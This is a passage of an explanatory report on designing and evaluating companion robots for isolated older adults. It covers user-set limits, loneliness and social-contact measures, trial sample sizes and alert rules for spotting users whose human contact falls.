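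Another danger is assuming that low use means failure. A woman who talks to her robot for five minutes a day may be getting all she wants from it. A participant in *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), which asked community members about robots for well-being, worried that once a robot exists, people assume it should be used. An agency that has paid for 200 robots may assume this too.

### What older people ask for

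Older people who help researchers design robots have often asked for control over interruptions. In *Promising directions for human-robot interactions defined by older adults*, Ostrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked for a year with 28 Americans aged 70 to 94, who each lived with a Jibo for at least a month. Participants wanted to turn individual functions on or off and to choose how often the robot reminded them. They also wanted it to prompt conversations with family and friends, and to avoid interrupting people. Some feared they would depend on it and lose abilities through disuse. Living with the robot made participants surer of their opinions but didn't remove these concerns.

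*Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze, 2024) describes workshops with 28 Swedish adults aged 66 to 86. Participants wanted a robot that was active when they were alone and quiet when friends visited, and that offered to call family or friends if they felt lonely. A designer could add a rule that stops all the robot's prompts while another person is in the room. However, some participants also wanted the robot to listen to the visit and discuss it afterwards, which their guests might not welcome.

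Some of the participants' other wishes would lengthen conversations. One man thought the robot had to ask a lonely woman many questions so that she could put her worries into words. A limit based only on minutes would restrict that conversation as much as one prolonged by cliffhangers. The participants had only watched a two-minute demonstration, and most lived with a partner, so they might want something different after a month alone with the robot.

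### Who sets the limit

Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, argues that a home robot should never act paternalistically towards a competent older person by interfering with their choices for their own good. A daughter may be entitled to hide her father's salt because of their relationship, but a robot has no such relationship with him. Liedo would leave conflicts between the father's welfare and his wishes to the people around him, and says he should always be able to tell the robot to stop or go away.

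If the standard is to avoid paternalism, a cap on the robot's reward for interaction is acceptable, because it limits what the robot tries to get from the user and leaves the user's choices alone. A robot that locks itself at nine in the evening against the user's wishes is paternalistic. If the user asked for the lock, it is more like a smoker asking a friend to hold his cigarettes.

Setting limits for each user could begin with a conversation before the robot arrives. Someone could ask them whom they see in an ordinary week, which of those contacts they would hate to lose, and when they want the robot to be silent. Their answers would set the minimum human contact and the quiet hours. Someone should also explain plainly that the robot will stop trying to interest them after a while but will still answer if they talk to it.

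The user may later want to change her limits, but the robot may have influenced that wish, which is again the problem Carroll and colleagues describe. One compromise is to apply stricter limits immediately and looser ones after a week, if she agreed to the delay at the start. The robot should never suggest loosening the limits.

All this becomes harder when a user's memory fails. *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, a review, found that robots could support people's autonomy by helping with tasks and memory, but also raised concerns about outside control. Liedo says that someone who has lost capacity is no longer a suitable user for this type of robot, but capacity usually fades gradually and differs from one decision to another. A woman may be unable to follow an explanation of a reward function and still know that she wants the robot to be quiet. Removing the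 robot could also distress a user who has come to rely on it. And the most isolated people may lack the relatives and professionals Liedo relies on to settle conflicts.

A user could name someone in advance to adjust the robot's limits if she becomes unable to. This person shouldn't benefit from her use of the robot, which rules out the company and perhaps a son who wants fewer phone calls from her. The person would need to know her habits as well as her condition. A participant in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) said the robot should know "if the person likes being told or asked".

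A user's earlier instructions should count, but they should not bind her permanently. Suppose she once asked for silence after nine, but now wakes frightened at 3 a.m. and calms down when the robot speaks. Keeping to the old rule would leave her afraid. The person she named to oversee the robot could let it say a few words at night and have it alert a carer if she stays upset. After a month, that person could check whether she is sleeping better or waking in order to talk to the robot.

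## Outcome measures that would detect harmful over-engagement

Usage logs and satisfaction surveys are the easiest evidence to collect, and most trials add a loneliness scale. Results on all three can improve while the user sees less and less of other people.

### Good scores and less company

In an invented case, a woman of 84 lives alone. Her son visits for two hours every Saturday, her sister rings for 20 minutes every day, and she plays cards with three friends for three hours every Wednesday. A year after she gets a robot, the visits and card games have dropped to every other week, and her sister rings four times a week.

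| Measure | First week with the robot | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions with the robot per day | 20 | 50 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 4 | 5 |
| UCLA loneliness score, 20–80 | 46 | 41 |
| De Jong Gierveld loneliness score, 0–6 | 3 | 1 |
| Lubben network score, 0–30 (higher means more contacts) | 12 | 12 |
| Time with other people per week | 440 minutes | 230 minutes |

Only the last row shows that she has lost almost half of her human contact. Her loneliness could still fall if she came to want less company. For example, she might have wanted ten hours a week and got a little over seven, and now want four and get just under four. The gap between the company she wants and the company she gets would have shrunk from almost three hours to almost nothing, although she has lost three and a half hours of contact. The robot may have met some of her need for company, or she may have got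 used to having less.

Social contact can also fall while loneliness stays the same when no robot is involved. In *Predictors and Correlates of Loneliness and Social Isolation in People With Dementia*, Rippon, Victor and colleagues (2026) followed people with mild-to-moderate dementia in Great Britain for two years. Participants' average loneliness score stayed at 1.4 out of 6, while their average Lubben score fell from 15.4 to 14.6. About half of those who answered the Lubben questions at the start did not answer them at the end, so part of that fall may reflect a change in who responded.

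A fall in contact doesn't prove harm, since the woman may have grown tired of cards, but it is a reason for someone to ask her why.

### Loneliness scales

Half of the UCLA scale's 20 statements are worded negatively, such as "I feel isolated from others", and half positively, according to *Sensor-Based Assessment of Social Isolation and Loneliness in Older Adults*. ONS's *Review of existing loneliness measures* sets out a common short version with three questions: how often the person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated. Each answer is scored from 1 ("hardly ever or never") to 3 ("often"), for a total of 3 to 9. A woman who thinks of her robot as a companion can truthfully answer that she hardly ever lacks companionship.

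*Research on the measurement of loneliness* (Alma Economics, 2025) reviewed these scales for the British government and found little evidence on how well any of them detects change in one person. Moving from "often" to "sometimes" lonely may be a great relief, but it changes the answer by only one step. The experts Alma Economics interviewed considered the full UCLA scale too long and abstract for many people with cognitive impairment.

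Petersen, Austin and colleagues (2015) had this problem in Portland, Oregon, in *Time Out-of-Home and Cognitive, Physical, and Emotional Wellbeing of Older Adults*. They put the 20 statements online for 85 people who lived alone, and 43 gave no usable score, including 8 of the 10 people with mild cognitive impairment. A paper form or an interviewer would probably have reached more of them.

The short De Jong Gierveld scale, reproduced in USC GWEP's *DeJong Gierveld Loneliness Scale* (2019), is better suited to judging a robot. Three of its six statements concern emotional loneliness: a sense of emptiness, missing having people around, and often feeling rejected. The other three concern social loneliness: whether the person has people to rely on, to trust completely and to feel close to. People answer "yes", "more or less" or "no", and each answer that indicates loneliness adds a point. A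 total of 2 to 4 means moderate loneliness, and 5 or 6 means severe.

The three social statements explicitly mention people, so a robot is less likely to change the answers. If emotional loneliness falls while social loneliness rises, the robot may be comforting someone who is losing touch with friends, so researchers should report the two scores separately. But each score has only four possible values, and "more or less" always counts as a lonely answer, so someone who goes from missing people badly to missing them a little gets the same score. Another limitation is that one statement is about having "enough" close people, which is easier to agree with for a person who wants fewer.

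The scale is usable in the earlier stages of dementia. In Rippon and colleagues' study, researchers read the questions aloud in people's homes, and 93% of participants completed the scale at the first visit. The completion rate doesn't show that the answers were accurate, and the study included nobody with severe dementia.

### Counting people

The six-question Lubben scale measures a person's social network. *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* describes the questions. Three are about how many relatives the person sees or hears from at least once a month, could call on for help, and can talk to about private matters. The other three are the same questions about friends. Each answer is scored from 0 for "none" to 5 for "nine or more", for a total of up to 30. *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation* explains that a score below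 12 counts as isolation because the person has, on average, fewer than two people for each kind of contact or support.

Lubben scores drop when a person loses a relationship, but they may not change when one weakens. The card player counts her son and sister in all three family questions, which gives her 6 points. She sees three friends, could ask two for help and confides in one, which gives her another 6. Since she still hears from all five people at least once a month, her score stays at 12, and it would stay there even if her son visited only once a month.

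The Tokyo trial's questions about how often people met or phoned others would have detected the change. Murayama and Takase offered eight possible answers, from almost every day to never, and converted them into contacts per month. This measure doesn't include duration, so a two-minute call counts as much as a two-hour visit.

For one week every three months, the user could keep a diary of whom she saw or spoke to, for how long, and who got in touch first. Most people can manage a week, but few would keep a diary all year. Someone with memory loss will forget entries, and a care worker who fills in the diary for her only knows about part of her day.

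### Call logs, door sensors and visits

Automatic records don't depend on the user's memory. Researchers in Oregon attached monitors to the landlines of 26 older adults for six months, according to *Pervasive Computing Technologies to Continuously Assess Alzheimer’s Disease Progression and Intervention Efficacy*. The devices recorded when someone lifted the receiver, when the phone rang and which numbers the person dialled. They missed mobile calls and in-person conversations. A simple count of calls also doesn't distinguish sales calls from calls with family. Phone use varied with people's cognition, so a change in calls may be unrelated to a robot.

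Petersen and colleagues measured time out of the home with motion sensors in every room and contact sensors on the outside doors. For each five-minute interval, their software estimated whether anyone was home, with 94% sensitivity and 98% specificity. In their model, a UCLA loneliness score 10 points higher went with up to 28 fewer minutes out of the house a day. People with mild cognitive impairment also spent less time out.

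Time out of the home is a poor measure of social contact because it includes an hour alone on a park bench but not a friend's visit. It also varies with weather and season, so if a robot is delivered in September, a drop caused by a cold December could be wrongly attributed to the robot. And the method has been shown to work only for people who live alone. Petersen and colleagues had to exclude days when someone had an overnight guest.

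Visits are best recorded by the people who make them. Home-care agencies usually log their workers' arrivals and departures, and relatives can sign a visitors' book by the door. Paid and unpaid visits need separate totals. A visitors' book works even if the user has severe dementia, but relatives forget to sign it.

### Dependence questionnaires and relatives' reports

Most questionnaires about dependence on AI are written for chatbots, and their scores are hard to interpret as evidence of harm. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) tests a scale with one group of statements about relying on a language model for decisions and another about relying on it for company. The second group includes "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". A lonely man whose robot works as intended would agree with that statement, which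 would raise his dependence score. A statement about losing track of time spent with the system comes closer to measuring over-engagement.

*Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a 20-item questionnaire developed from interviews with 52 emotionally engaged chatbot users and tested on 673 users in China. One of its four parts measures separation anxiety, which is close to dependence. Another measures romantic intimacy, which would be unsuitable for a robot seal. The interviewees were 18 to 35 years old, so the questionnaire would need new testing with people in their eighties.

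*Attachment to artificial intelligence* (Kasturiratna and Hartanto, 2025) presents a 15-item scale, part of which measures social substitution. Lonelier people were more likely to turn to AI as a substitute for human connection, but stronger attachment also went with higher life satisfaction. A high score alone is therefore no reason to take a robot away, though it would be more worrying if the person's contact diary also showed less and less contact with other people.

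All these questionnaires require people to remember and judge their own habits. For someone with advanced memory loss, a care worker could instead note what the person does while the robot is charging. Searching the flat for the robot or refusing lunch until it comes back would be signs of dependence.

Relatives can report on an older person too, but *The development and preliminary validation of a multidimensional assessment scale for loneliness* warns that their view of someone's loneliness can differ from the person's own. Having other people present during an interview may also affect the older person's answers. A son knows more about his visits than about his mother's feelings, so it is better to ask him when he last visited and who suggested it. He may exaggerate if he feels guilty, and he may not know that she has stopped seeing her friends.

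### What published trials have measured

Most robot trials have measured loneliness but not contact with other people. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, a review of nine studies of robots and other AI, found that most used a version of the UCLA loneliness scale, and six reported a significant fall in loneliness. Some also measured whether people feel that others would help them (perceived social support), but this is not a measure of contact, since someone can feel well supported by a daughter who no longer visits.

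In *Effectiveness of Technology Interventions in Addressing Social Isolation, Connectedness, and Loneliness*, Balki, Hayes and Holland (2022) counted 16 of 22 robot studies as effective at improving social connectedness. That category covers loneliness as well as isolation, so these results don't show that participants kept their human contacts. Across all the technologies in the review, fewer than 28% of the underlying studies were randomised.

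The Tokyo trial is the main exception, though oddly its listed limitations include not collecting data on how often people had contact. The month-long chatbot trial by MIT and OpenAI measured dependence, problematic use and time with real people, but its participants were not isolated older adults. No published trial of a companion robot appears to have used the Lubben scale, door sensors or a contact diary.

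### Comparing a robot with a weekly phone call

*Reducing Loneliness and Social Isolation Through the HELPeN Telephone-Call Program* (Hernández-López, García-González and colleagues, 2025) provides a model for a comparison group that gets human befriending instead of a robot. Nursing students in south-east Spain had 25 hours of training, then phoned lonely or poorly supported older people for about 30 minutes a week for 36 weeks. Interviewers who did not know who was getting the calls questioned all 119 participants every three months, and again three months after the calls ended. Loneliness fell significantly more among those who got the calls.

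A robot trial could copy most of this, including the 12-month follow-up. It should not copy the rule that removed people who stopped answering the volunteer, since they may be the ones who disliked the service. People who stop using their robot should also stay in the analysis.

The volunteer's calls would add 30 minutes of human contact a week by design, so researchers should report contact with and without those calls to see whether either group is losing touch with friends and relatives. A third group could get a plain device, such as a tablet with the same music and games that never speaks first. If the tablet group lost as much contact as the robot group, the cause would probably be new entertainment at home rather than the robot's social behaviour.

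### Varying the prompts

Random variation in how often a robot speaks first can separate the effect of heavy use from the reasons people use a robot heavily. Suppose a robot gives each person either 4 or 12 prompts a day, chosen by chance for each fortnight. In the fortnights with 12 prompts, people use it for 20 more minutes a day and spend 5 fewer minutes with other people. The estimated effect of each extra minute of use is then

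$$\frac{-5}{20} = -0.25$$

minutes of human contact. This holds only if the prompts affect contact through use alone. A prompt to ring a sister would break that condition, so such prompts should stay the same in both kinds of fortnight.

Switching the number of prompts every two weeks would reveal quick effects, such as unanswered phone calls, but would miss slower ones, such as a son gradually getting out of the habit of visiting. Researchers would have to keep each person on the same number of prompts for a year to detect those.

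A year-long trial also avoids seasonal differences between the first and last measurements, since both fall in the same month. Few trials last that long. *Telepresence Robot Intervention to Reduce Loneliness and Social Isolation in Older Adults* describes a planned study of a robot that lets relatives visit by video. Participants keep the robot for 12 weeks and answer questions again at week 24, which is long enough to see whether any benefit continues after the robot is gone, but the study is not randomised.

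### A planned week without the robot

Murayama and Takase note in their later analysis that they did not compare the same person's time with and without the robot. A planned robot-free week would make that comparison possible. Half of the users, chosen at random, would give up their robots for a week while the others kept theirs, and both groups would fill in a contact diary.

If a woman rings her sister more often during a week without the robot and feels fine, the robot was probably taking up time she would otherwise spend with people. If she is miserable and her contacts stay the same, she may have had nobody to ring even before the robot arrived, in which case it was filling empty hours. Or her friends may have given up on her during the past year, and a week is too short to win them back. Telling these apart requires a record of her contacts from before the robot arrived.

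She should know about the week in advance and be able to end it early. Pill reminders and fall alarms would have to continue by other means. For someone with dementia who will not remember why the robot has gone, the distress may outweigh anything learned from the week.

### How many people a trial needs

Small trials are likely to miss a loss of contact even if they measure it well. Suppose researchers want to detect an average loss of 30 minutes a week, and weekly contact has a standard deviation of 120 minutes. They want an 80% chance of detecting the loss with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of people in each group is

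$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 120^2 \times (1.96+0.84)^2}{30^2} \approx 251$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, $\delta$ is the loss to be detected, and the two $z$ values come from the normal distribution. With 36 people per group, the smallest loss the trial could reliably detect is

$$\delta = 120 \times (1.96+0.84) \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{36}} \approx 79 \text{ minutes}$$

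The Tokyo trial was about this size, which was large enough to detect the 7-point difference in loneliness that its researchers were looking for, but far too small to detect this kind of harm.

Measuring contact before the robot arrives can reduce the sample size a trial needs. If participants' contact at the start correlates at 0.7 with their contact at the end, adjusting for it multiplies the required sample size by $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, which reduces it from 251 to about 128 before allowing for dropouts.

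An average can also hide a severe loss among a few people. If one user in five loses two and a half hours of contact a week and the rest lose none, the average loss is 30 minutes. Researchers should also report how many people in each group lost more than, say, a third of their contact.

### Testing that contact has not fallen too far

A trial that finds no significant change in contact has not proved that nothing was lost, though people may read it that way. A non-inferiority test requires evidence that any loss is acceptably small. Before the trial, the researchers set a margin, which is the largest loss they would accept. The robot passes only if the confidence interval excludes any loss larger than the margin.

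With a margin of 30 minutes, an interval from −22 to +14 minutes would pass, and one from −45 to +35 would fail, even though it is centred close to zero. The Tokyo result would fail with a margin of one contact a week (about four a month), because its interval reached a loss of 7.6 a month. If the robot has no effect on contact, a test with a 30-minute margin again needs about 251 people per group for 80% power, or about 336 for 90%.

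Choosing the margin is a judgement about people's lives, so older people should help make it. Losing thirty minutes of contact may be trivial to someone with a large family but halve the company another person gets. A margin set as a share of each person's earlier contact would be fairer to people who have little. If many people in the robot group stop using their robots, the two groups will become more alike and the robot will pass more easily. The researchers should therefore check that it also passes among people who kept using it.

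### When to send someone round

Trials can measure effects on the average user, but an agency also needs to notice when a particular user is in trouble. The rule proposed below compares four weeks of robot use with the user's first month, and four weeks of human contact with a record made before the robot arrived. Its thresholds would need testing.

| What has changed | Response |
|---|---|
| Use up by half, contact steady, no distress | None |
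| Contact down by a third, use steady, no distress | Phone call within a week |
| Distress when the robot is off, nothing else | Phone call the next day |
| Use up by half and contact down by a third | Visit within a week |
| Distress, with either of the other changes | Visit within two days |

The card player's use has more than doubled and her contact has fallen by 48%, so she would get a visit within a week. Reports of distress should come from her, a relative or a care worker, because software that infers distress from a voice would add surveillance and make mistakes. Any mention of suicide needs an immediate response, whatever the other figures are.

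The rule doesn't work for someone who had almost no contact to begin with, because their contact can't fall much further. That person should get a visit every few months even if nothing changes.

Suppose an agency has 200 robots in use and 10 users are being harmed. If the rule flags 8 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 190, the agency will make about 18 visits, more than half of them unnecessary. That error rate is tolerable because the unnecessary visits still give lonely people company.

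The visitor should first find out what happened. The woman's sister may be ill, or her friends may have moved the card game to an evening when she can't get a lift. She may also be happy with how things are. If she isn't, the visitor could offer to reduce the robot's prompts, arrange transport or speak to her son. Nobody should arrive intending to take the robot away, or users will learn to hide their distress.

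### Who sees the data

The alerts should go to a named care coordinator who does not work for the robot's maker. The company has an interest in treating heavy use as success, and it doesn't need to know how often a customer's son visits. Relatives should see the contact record only if the user agrees, since she may not want her daughter to know how rarely her son visits. The robot's reward signal should also exclude these figures.

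Contact records reveal more about a person's private life than a count of robot interactions does. A list of dialled numbers could show that a woman has been ringing a cancer clinic or a solicitor, and a door sensor shows when the house is empty. The friends who ring her have not agreed to be in a database. *Understanding the psychological experiences of loneliness in later life* notes that the privacy and ethical problems of detecting loneliness with sensors are still unresolved.

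A device in the home could avoid much of this risk by adding up the week's minutes, sending only the total and deleting the rest. The coordinator would then know that contact had fallen but not with whom, and would have to ask. Some people will still dislike having their calls counted, and a few may make fewer of them. They should be able to refuse the monitoring and keep the robot, with a visit every three months in place of the sensors.
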